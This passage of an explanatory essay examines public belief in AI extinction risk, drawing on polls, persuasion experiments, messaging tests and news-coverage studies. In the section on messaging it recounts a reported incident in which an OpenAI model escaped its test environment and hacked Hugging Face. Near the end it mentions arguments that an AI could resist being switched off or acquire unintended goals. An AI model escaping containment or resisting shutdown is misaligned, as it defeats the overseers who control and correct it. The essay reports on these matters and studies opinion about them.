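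Few people have done more about the worry than answer such questions. SmarterArticles describes a march in London on 28 February 2026, from OpenAI's office past those of Google DeepMind and Meta. About 300 people took part, even though Britain is among the countries where fear of extinction is most common. PauseAI, one of the organisers, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. But the march was six months before the September warnings, and turnout depends both on how many people agree with the organisers and on how well the organisers can reach them.

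People have also kept using AI. In the Yahoo poll of October 2025, 53 percent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, but 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that Americans were using AI more but viewing it less favorably.

Using a chatbot is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe in the danger. A person who gives up chatbots loses something useful without noticeably changing the chance of extinction. Some people who worry about climate change still fly for much the same reason. The absence of a mass movement is better evidence, but SmarterArticles declared that "nothing happened" when the warnings were only five weeks old, which was premature. Support for same-sex marriage, one of its own examples of a belief that did produce a movement, took decades to do so.

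### Shallow belief or powerlessness

One explanation for the gap is that the belief is shallow. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that the subject was new to most respondents and that polls might be collecting pseudo-opinions, answers that people make up on the spot. This would explain why wording changes the results of extinction polls so much, and why hardly anyone mentions AI in response to open-ended questions.

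Alternatively, people may hold the belief sincerely but see nothing they can do about it. In the Rethink Priorities poll, everyday worry about AI was more closely linked to expecting general harm from it than to expecting extinction. The researchers suggested that people may dwell on dangers such as losing a job because these are easier to imagine and people can think about how to adapt to them. In the AP-NORC poll of December 2025, 66 percent of Americans had little or no confidence that the government would make progress on the country's important problems in 2026. Because that result covers all problems, it is consistent with people feeling powerless about AI but doesn't show that they do.

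The data centre votes fit the second explanation a little better, since people acted against part of the AI industry once they could vote to block a building. But their reasons were mostly local, so the votes don't show what people who fear extinction would do with a similar chance to prevent it. Some of those people might sincerely believe in the danger and feel able to act, but still give priority to everyday concerns such as paying the rent.

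Researchers could separate these explanations by interviewing the same people more than once. If many people who call extinction likely one month call it unlikely the next, with no news to change their minds, the belief is probably shallow. Stable answers from people who also say that nothing they do would matter would point to powerlessness. Researchers could also offer everyone the chance to send a message to their member of Congress, and give a random half of them good evidence that such messages affect votes. That evidence should make people who fear extinction much more likely to write if powerlessness is the obstacle, but should make little difference if the belief is shallow. The messages could be about the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, according to SmarterArticles. The bill would also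 pause the development of the most advanced AI.

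## What warnings do to the people who read them

Polls measure what people believe, but they can't show what caused those beliefs. Experiments come closer because researchers randomly assign what people read. If headlines and posts cause the fear of AI catastrophe, people who read warnings should end up more afraid than people who don't, and the difference should last.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run from the University of Zurich in 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.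 To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

Participants then rated catastrophic harms, present harms and benefits on up to three measures. Capability was how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, the outcome. Likelihood was the chance of it happening within ten years, and impact was how significant it would be if it did. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines affected these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look statistically significant by chance, so they adjusted their p-values.

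| What people rated | Scale | Study | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
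| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people take catastrophe slightly more seriously. Ratings rose by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is 7 percent of the scale's range. On the 10-point scale they rose by about 3 percent of the range, which could be due to chance. Some of the effect may come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since they had just read five warnings.

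In Study 3, people in every group rated catastrophe as less likely than present harms, and AI as less capable of causing it. Yet they thought the two would have about equal impact if they happened, which is strange if they were picturing everyone dying. Perhaps they rated every serious harm as high-impact, or never pictured extinction.

### The distraction argument

Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test a common complaint, which is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The argument has three steps:

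1. People and institutions can attend to only so much.
2. Talk of extinction takes up some of that attention.
3. The attention comes at the expense of AI's present harms, and not of something unrelated such as sport or tax policy.

Few people would dispute the first two steps. The third is an empirical claim that could easily be wrong, because a frightening story about one danger of a technology might make people more alert to its other dangers.

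For individual readers, the Zurich results mostly count against the third step, the claim that worry about catastrophe displaces worry about bias and misinformation. If it did, people who read the catastrophe headlines should have rated those harms lower. In Study 1, they instead rated AI as more capable of causing those harms, and most of the other differences were too small to distinguish from zero.

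The exception is a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of present harms in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Study 3 did not reproduce it. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, less than 2 percent of the scale. Half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so the results might differ because of nationality as well as chance. A small distraction effect on this one measure is still possible.

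Ratings are also an imperfect measure of attention, because someone can rate every danger on a list highly but has limited time to read about them or write to a politician. Hoes said cautiously in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, went further and said that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

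Some people see a trade-off between extinction and other problems. In 2023, 26 percent of Americans disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 36 percent of those who disagreed, or about 9 percent of the population, said other priorities were more important. But they often named climate change, which suggests they were not objecting that extinction warnings draw attention away from biased algorithms.

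### Newsrooms and parliaments

The experiments can't settle whether extinction displaces other subjects in institutions such as newspapers and parliamentary committees, which have limited room for stories and hearings. An editor could drop a story about biased hiring software to make room for one about extinction, even if every reader would have cared about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

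Policy in 2023, when the extinction warnings first became prominent, gives mixed evidence on whether they crowded out other concerns about AI. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park a few days later concentrated on catastrophic risks, though its organisers said that other national and international bodies were better placed to handle other risks. The House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

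Another version of the argument is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and gives technology executives more say over the rules. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the worry and the investment, rather than the worry causing the investment. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but it questions whether talk of extinction made them prominent, which experiments on readers cannot determine.

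### Longer arguments

A person who hears the whole case that AI threatens human extinction might change their mind more than one who reads a headline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, where Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions at the end.

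About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed an anonymous survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded, by choosing one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent, which the paper summarises as a rise from 50 to 70 percent. That makes the change look bigger than it was, because the median can only move by whole ranges. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of respondents chose the same range both times.

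Newcomers to the subject moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

One explanation is that people who already knew the arguments had less to learn. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show that expertise makes people sceptical. Also, people rated their prior knowledge after the event, and an hour with Soares may have changed how much they thought they had known.

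The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 percent. The high starting figures show that this was an unusual audience. People who attend an evening talk with that title are more likely than most to find it persuasive, so the results can't be used to predict how the general public would respond. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or skip the second, the true change was smaller.

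The study also had no control group of people who answered the same questions twice but heard a different talk. It therefore cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a room where the speaker and most of the audience take the danger seriously. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure, which anonymity reduces but does not remove. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study.

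Written arguments did much less in a poll of 500 people by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The group's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the work small and scrappy. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would make humanity go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again. Twenty percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

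One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it more compelling than most of the real ones, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Much of the change in estimates, up or down, was probably noise.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. It included experts' estimate of around a 5 percent chance of extinction, and a reader of the post suggested that this number lowered participants' answers. That is plausible, because the participants' average estimate was already 24 percent and their median 11 percent.

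Counterarguments had a stronger effect. In an early round, AI Impacts listed replies beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate while only 7 raised it. If moves up and down had been equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur about one time in 80. Only 40 people took part, and AI Impacts compared separate rounds instead of assigning people at random to see the replies, so the result is tentative but worth following up. Kestin's objections at Harvard did not have the same effect, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them.

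Very short messages barely change opinion. In 2021 Bingaman, Brewer, Wilson and their colleagues showed some Americans a sentence saying that AI could "spell the end of humanity". Fifty-five percent of them supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of people who saw no message and 59 percent of those who read that AI could improve lives.

### Everyday harms or catastrophe

Campaigners care more about whether a message gets people to act than whether it changes a rating. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about everyday harms do this better than messages about extinction. They believe the danger of extinction is real, and they want to help campaigners create public demand for rules on AI.

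The paper's evidence includes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Asked about particular effects of AI, 60 percent were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. But the paper also cites various polls in which around 60 percent of people are concerned about loss of control. On these figures alone, everyday harms don't worry more people than catastrophe does.

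The stronger evidence comes from a separate test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. Jobs came first overall, messages about children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

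The ranking is based on nearly 16,000 choices, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling error. But it ranks particular sentences, and the three about extinction are a small sample of what could be said on the subject. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one unpopular message about an AI therapist. The method also measures only relative appeal, so a message that comes last can still persuade people who see it on its own, as the Zurich headlines did to a small degree.

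The test also didn't measure whether people acted, for example by signing a petition or calling a politician. The paper's focus groups give a reason to doubt that the jobs messages would lead to either. Participants cared about losing work, but they tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the issue to politics.

The paper's explanations for why extinction messages failed come from other psychology research: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. All three are reasonable guesses, but the message test did not distinguish between them. The recommendation to campaign on jobs and children is more speculative, because it assumes that people mobilised by those subjects will support rules that also make catastrophe less likely.

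Focus groups held in the summer of 2026 give that assumption some support. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how a consultancy played messages to conservative and liberal Americans and recorded their reactions. In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

The same research complicates the advice to avoid the subject. In July, the first script pointed to warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced them with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and Engagious reports that catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them. A script promising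 miracles in health, food and the economy mostly failed to convince them. Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not fully explain the change. Still, the difference between rounds suggests that people dismiss catastrophe partly because they lack an example, which a real incident can supply.

Making a danger feel personal does not always change what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people worked with an AI system to write a story about how a distant problem would affect their own lives. Compared with reading an expert's story, this made cuts to science funding and attacks on satellites feel closer by similar amounts, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Support for policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites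 but only 0.16 for science funding, with no clear gain over writing about something unrelated in the science funding case. As at Harvard, people who knew less about the subject generally moved more. Neither experiment concerned extinction, which is harder to fit into a story about an everyday problem such as a delayed medical appointment or a failed satnav.

### How long the effects last

Hoes and Gilardi, Kestin and Soares, and AI Impacts all measured opinions in the same sitting or on the same evening as the message, so none of them could tell whether any fear it caused would fade within days or last for years.

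General research on persuasion suggests that most of the effect fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after a written conversation in which an AI system or a human had tried to change their minds. In the two studies with comparable figures, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. If the rise of about 6 points at Harvard faded as fast as the human persuaders' effect, about a third of a point would remain by the following winter.

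But people usually see warnings repeatedly. Someone who sees a new one every week may never have time to calm down, and none of these experiments tested that. Concern in YouGov's polls dipped between the open letter of 2023 and the end of 2024, which is at least consistent with the effect of warnings fading. It had recovered by spring 2026, after more warnings but also more than a year of rapid improvement in AI.

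## How the news media cover AI catastrophe

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), a report for the Abundance Institute, a think tank in Salt Lake City, argues that the news media give far too much room to warnings of AI catastrophe. It accepts that AI can do real harm, but says that existential risk "gets most of the attention, while other risks are downplayed". Existing counts of articles suggest that this claim is wrong about what newspapers publish, though it may be closer to the truth about what people read.

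### How researchers count news stories

Researchers study news coverage using content analysis. They choose outlets and dates, collect the articles that match a search, and sort them into categories under written rules. Each of these choices can change the result.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, excluding those that require a subscription, such as the New York Times. The New York Times was the main source in six of the largest earlier studies, although most people get their news from free sites. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) identified 178,172 articles but could retrieve only 31,252, because the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared.

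The share of AI coverage that is about catastrophe also depends on which articles a study counts. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 318 opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers that mentioned AI, but judged only 74 of them to be about it. Any given number of pieces about catastrophe would be a much smaller share of the 318 than of the 74.

Researchers who sort articles by the risks they cover must decide whether a passing mention of a risk counts. Bruinsma's team counted a risk only if it was part of an article's core argument. They classed a risk as short-term if it was a concrete, current problem and long-term if it was hypothetical or existential, so their long-term category covers more than extinction.

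To check that the rules are clear, two people usually code the same material separately and compare their answers. A high rate of agreement can be less impressive than it looks. Suppose two coders each call two-thirds of sentences negative and divide the rest equally between neutral and positive. If they labelled sentences at random, they would still agree half the time:

(2/3)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 0.5

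If two coders would agree on half the sentences by chance, agreement on 75 percent is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and would be 0.5 in this case. Ryazanov's two coders, who used three categories, agreed on more than 75 percent of sentences, so their results are useful but not exact.

Studies of tens of thousands of articles rely on software because there are too many to read. A topic model groups articles whose words tend to appear together. Ryazanov and his colleagues point out that these groups are mostly subjects such as AI and governance or AI and healthcare. Stories about a hearing on extinction and a hearing on biased hiring software could easily end up in the same group. Sentiment scores measure how positive or negative the words are, so a column mocking the fear of extinction might score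 as negative as one that shares it.

Language models can follow more detailed rules, but their answers also need checking. Allaham and his colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort descriptions of harm into categories, and compared its answers with 300 that they had sorted by hand. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of true cases it found, was 0.90 out of 1. Bruinsma's team briefly tried Gemma, a smaller model from Google, and found its risk labels too unreliable to use.

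### Before and after ChatGPT

For a long time, most AI coverage was hopeful. Ryazanov and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that most studies reported an overall positive tone that was becoming slightly more negative. Favourable stories were about business, healthcare and education, while unfavourable ones were about bias, job losses, loss of control and war.

Fear of losing control of AI appeared in the American press well before the warnings of 2023. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a 2017 study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of New York Times coverage, which documented growing concern about losing control as well as hope for AI's medical uses. The press often covered more ordinary risks too. Bruinsma and his colleagues cite research by Nguyen on coverage from 2010 to 2022, in which 47 percent of articles centred on AI explicitly mentioned risks. The four kinds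 of risk in that study were cybercrime and cyberwar, false information, surveillance and biased data.

Ryazanov's team collected 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Eight of their outlets were American, five British and five Indian. Software found 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI and labelled the situations they described, such as a warning or a risk. The two coders then read 200 danger-related sentences from each six-month period. Ranges in the table show the two coders' separate results.

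| | Six months before ChatGPT | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with danger-related language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related sentences in which AI is the source of danger | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Danger-related sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |

The number of articles with danger-related language rose more than sevenfold:

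before: 132 × 0.377 ≈ 50 a month

after: 842 × 0.448 ≈ 377 a month

Most of that increase came from growth in AI coverage overall, which rose a little more than sixfold on these figures (tenfold, according to the paper's abstract). Readers would have seen many more frightening stories about AI even if journalists' tone had stayed the same.

The tone also changed. Some of the rise from 37.7 to 44.8 percent may have come from articles mentioning AI more often, about 12 times on average, up from 9, which gave each article more chances to include a danger word. But danger-related language also grew by about a quarter as a share of all the language the software labelled, and sentences about warnings became three times as common.

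Broad or unspecified threats accounted for 40 to 52 percent of the rise in sentences that present AI as the danger, depending on the coder. Much of the rest came from sentences about particular uses of AI, such as fraud and cheating in exams. A "broad or unspecified" threat could be human extinction or only a vague mention of "the risks of AI", so extinction probably featured in well under a third of the danger-related sentences, even after ChatGPT.

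The articles end on 31 May 2023, a day after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so they show almost none of its effect. They cover the March letter calling for a pause, but the letter and ChatGPT's release fall in the same half of the data, so comparing the halves can't show how much of the alarm came from each.

### Testing the technopanic claim

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue from examples, some of them striking. In June 2023 *Time* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover. They also list alarmed opinion pieces in the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Guardian. These examples show that prominent publications covered AI catastrophe, but not that this coverage crowded out other risks, because they leave out everything else those publications printed. The report supports its claim that the existential threat has recently had the most attention with an article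 Weiss-Blatt herself published on 1 March 2023, three weeks before the pause letter.

Allaham and colleagues' data are a better test. They cover January 2022 to October 2024, which includes the period the Abundance Institute complains about in its report. Of the articles the researchers retrieved, 12,385 described at least one harm from AI. The researchers used GPT-4o to summarise the harms and sort them into seven categories. The category closest to loss of control is "AI system safety, failures and limitations". It includes AI pursuing its own goals and AI with dangerous capabilities, but also chatbot mistakes, decisions nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems.

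Across all six countries, 19 percent of the articles that described any harm (2,366 articles) mentioned one in this category, while 36 percent mentioned social, economic or environmental harms and 33 percent mentioned deliberate misuse. Even if every article in this category was about extinction, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the press gives existential risk most of its space.

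Some stories about catastrophe will have gone into other categories. Misuse includes AI-designed weapons, for example, and another category includes people handing over too many decisions to machines. But misuse also covers disinformation, surveillance and fraud, and Allaham and his colleagues mention very few stories about biological weapons. A more serious limitation is that their figures are averages over almost three years. Extinction could have dominated the news for a few weeks in spring 2023 without changing those averages much.

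Attention can also mean what people read. On this the Abundance Institute report has better evidence, although it is only two examples. The Financial Times' most-read story on one day in April 2023 was a column about "God-like AI", and an editor at the Guardian said that a piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Suppose that an extinction story gets five times as many readers as any other story about AI's harms. Extinction would then take up half of all reading about those harms if it made up one story in six:

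(1/6 × 5) / (1/6 × 5 + 5/6 × 1) = 0.5

One in six is 17 percent, just below the 19 percent for the whole system safety category. So the claim could be true of readers only if nearly all the stories in that category were about extinction, or if the readership gap were larger than a factor of five. Neither seems likely, and the factor of five comes from a comparison with cheerful stories, which may be less popular than stories about deepfakes or job losses.

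The report also predicts that the doomsaying will become less dominant. It borrows a "panic cycle" from the Center for Data Innovation, in which fear of a new technology grows, peaks and fades as people get used to it. The centre is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, and ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”* (2023) announced the centre's analysis that May. Warnings of AI catastrophe were national news again in September 2026, more than three years later. That counts against a simple version of the cycle, but the theory gives no dates, so its supporters can say the peak has not come yet.

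### Whom journalists quote

A few experts dominated the coverage long before ChatGPT. According to Ryazanov and his colleagues, Brennen and others studied three decades of American and British news and found that the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space in both countries. Women were 6 percent of the experts, and people from industry appeared more than academics. The reporting was also concentrated, with one New York Times journalist, Cade Metz, writing more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in a sample from four outlets.

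When journalists rely on so few experts, coverage can shift if two or three of them change their minds, even if opinion in the rest of the field stays the same. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, both gave stark public warnings in 2023.

After ChatGPT launched, AI stories included more quotations and more references to executives and politicians. Ryazanov's software counted types of sentence but didn't record what the quoted people thought, so it can't show whether people who expect catastrophe got more space than people who dismiss it.

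As Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors point out, journalists covering the pause letter interviewed Max Tegmark, the head of the Future of Life Institute, but readers heard little from most of the other signatories. The researchers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed some of the early signatories and found that most did not expect an apocalypse, and many were far more worried about present problems. One told them he "disagreed with almost every line". News stories that presented the letter as thousands of experts predicting doom therefore exaggerated how many of them expected it.

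In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) makes a different complaint, that a documentary film treats the views of Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, and Yudkowsky as deserving equal weight. Equal time is reasonable if AI researchers are divided, but it misleads viewers if nearly all of them are on one side.

In Sweden, people outside politics wrote most of the opinion pieces. Of the 74 articles that Bruinsma and colleagues analysed, academics wrote 31, company representatives 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10, while people from companies and universities wrote the other 4 together. From 2022 onwards, these writers put more emphasis on short-term risks. The articles run to October 2023, so they cover the months after both of that year's famous warnings. A panic about extinction in Swedish newspapers should have shifted their opinion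 pages away from short-term risks, though 74 articles over more than two decades is a small sample.

### American and foreign coverage

The six-country data can be used to roughly test whether American outlets run more catastrophe stories than outlets in other countries. The percentages are shares of the articles that described at least one harm from AI, and an article can count in several columns.

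| Country | Articles | AI system safety | Deliberate misuse | Social, economic and environmental harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 20.1% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Britain | 2,114 | 18.9% | 38.0% | 36.8% |
| India | 1,255 | 14.8% | 34.6% | 28.9% |
| Australia | 561 | 14.4% | 38.7% | 34.6% |
| Israel | 266 | 21.4% | 35.0% | 25.2% |
| South Africa | 206 | 18.4% | 32.5% | 44.7% |

The American figure for system safety is close to those for Britain, Israel and South Africa, and chance could explain the differences. The gaps of 5 to 6 points with India and Australia are too large for chance alone to explain if the articles are independent of one another. But about three-quarters of the Indian articles came from two outlets, the Times of India and NDTV, so their habits could account for much of India's gap. The category also mixes loss of control with ordinary malfunctions, so American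 outlets might write more than others about unreliable chatbots but no more about extinction.

Within the United States, right-leaning and left-leaning outlets ran different stories in this category. Allaham and his colleagues give examples of right-leaning outlets writing about AI annihilating humankind and left-leaning ones writing about the weak safeguards on ChatGPT. They did not count how common each kind of story was, and outlets rated as clearly right-wing supplied only about 6 percent of the American articles.

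Bruinsma and his colleagues cite a study by Xian and others, who found that American articles about generative AI were more positive overall than those from other English-speaking countries, mainly because of specialist and local outlets. American articles paid more attention to business, while British and Australian articles focused more on regulation and security. Dandurand and others argue that mainstream Canadian newspapers avoid controversies about AI because they treat the national AI industry as a cause to promote.

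None of the three collections of articles includes Chinese-language news, so they can't show how often state or commercial media in China discuss loss of control. Allaham and his colleagues mention a 2022 comparison of the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post, but it came before the warnings of 2023, and the South China Morning Post is an English-language Hong Kong newspaper that doesn't represent well the media most Chinese people follow. They also mention a 2025 study of 12 rich and poor countries by Ittefaq and others, but describe it as mapping the general discussion of AI, such as its main subjects and tone. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) points out that researchers who analyse AI news have paid little attention to risks. A proper comparison would need a separate count of extinction and loss-of-control stories in each country, with the same rules in every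 language.

It is also unclear how far foreign newspapers repeat American sources. The Abundance Institute report describes a Guardian feature from July 2023 of five essays on how AI might destroy the world. The contributors included Tegmark, Bengio, who is Canadian, and Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who both work in the United States. But the earliest headline about extinction in the report came from a British tabloid, the Daily Star, in January 2023.

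Such sources are hard to classify. Tegmark, for example, was born in Sweden and works in the United States, and Swedish media sometimes call on him as an expert. Sweden also has Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, who has become more sceptical of rapid AI development. None of the three teams recorded where each person quoted in an extinction story lives and works, or which articles foreign outlets copied from American ones.

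### Coverage and public opinion

Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors attribute rising worry in opinion polls to this coverage. They consider a Monmouth University poll the most revealing. It asked Americans in 2015 and 2023 how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44 to 56 percent.

The burst of alarm that the authors blame can't have caused the increase, because it came after Monmouth published the second result on 15 February 2023. The next day, the New York Times published a columnist's disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which the authors call a turning point in the coverage. The pause letter followed five weeks later. Earlier stories might have contributed, including one in 2022 about a Google engineer who believed that a chatbot was sentient. But by February 2023 ChatGPT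 had also been available for eleven weeks, and people may have become worried after trying it.

A new product can both make people uneasy and prompt journalists to write about it, so coverage and fear can rise together without either causing the other. Public interest can also drive coverage. If a worst-case story gets five times the audience of a hopeful one, an editor has a reason to commission another.

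There is good evidence that coverage can affect opinion. Bruinsma and his colleagues cite research by Shehata and Strömbäck, who found that people in Sweden came to see issues as more important after the traditional news media covered them more. But coverage could make extinction seem a more important issue without making people think it more likely. Even the effect on importance is hard to see for AI in the United States, where hardly anyone names technology when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem.

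Differences between the parties also suggest that more coverage of AI catastrophe doesn't simply make people more afraid of it. Right-leaning outlets may write more about annihilation, but in ABC's poll of October 2026 Republicans were less likely than Democrats to see a high risk of extinction. This evidence is weak, because the news articles are at least two years older than the poll and Republicans don't read only right-leaning outlets.

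Researchers could learn more by interviewing the same people every month, recording which outlets they follow, and counting the warnings in those outlets. If coverage causes fear, fear should rise more among people whose outlets have recently published more warnings than among other people. But the same pattern could appear if worried people switch to outlets that publish more warnings. A strike or a new paywall that suddenly cut readers off from a newspaper would be a better test, because those readers would not have chosen to see fewer warnings.

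## Online communities and the spread of warnings

The basic idea that AI could cause a catastrophe is older than the internet and came mostly from academics. The best support for blaming the internet for the fear is that people argued about AI catastrophe on mailing lists and web forums long before newspapers took much interest in it.

### Where people worked out the argument

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, warned in the journal *Science* in 1960 that people had better be sure they have given a machine the purpose they really want if they can't interfere with it once it is running. That is close to what researchers now call the alignment problem. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good,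 who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person designs a still cleverer one, and so on. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Together, these three argued that machines could overtake people, pursue the wrong purpose and become impossible to stop, which is most of the case for fearing an AI catastrophe. They did so before web forums existed, and two of them were British.

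Online communities developed this outline into a detailed theory. In the 1990s Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote to the Extropians mailing list, whose members expected technology to transform humanity. Yudkowsky started his own list in the early 2000s and the forum LessWrong in 2009. The Effective Altruism Forum, for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, opened a few years later. Members of these communities spent years discussing questions that few university departments would take up, such as whether a machine with an ordinary goal would resist being switched off because it could not achieve the goal once it was off.

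Much of the work still appeared in conventional academic channels. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained in a 2008 conference paper why an AI might resist being switched off, and Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published a technical paper on how a trained system could acquire goals its developers never intended, and also posted it in instalments on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site. Hubinger later became a central figure in the alarm of September 2026.

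Some of the best-known people warning about AI did not need the forums to become worried. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that when Hinton left Google in 2023, Hinton said he had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. Hinton may have encountered the forums' arguments, but the reason he gave was progress in the technology.

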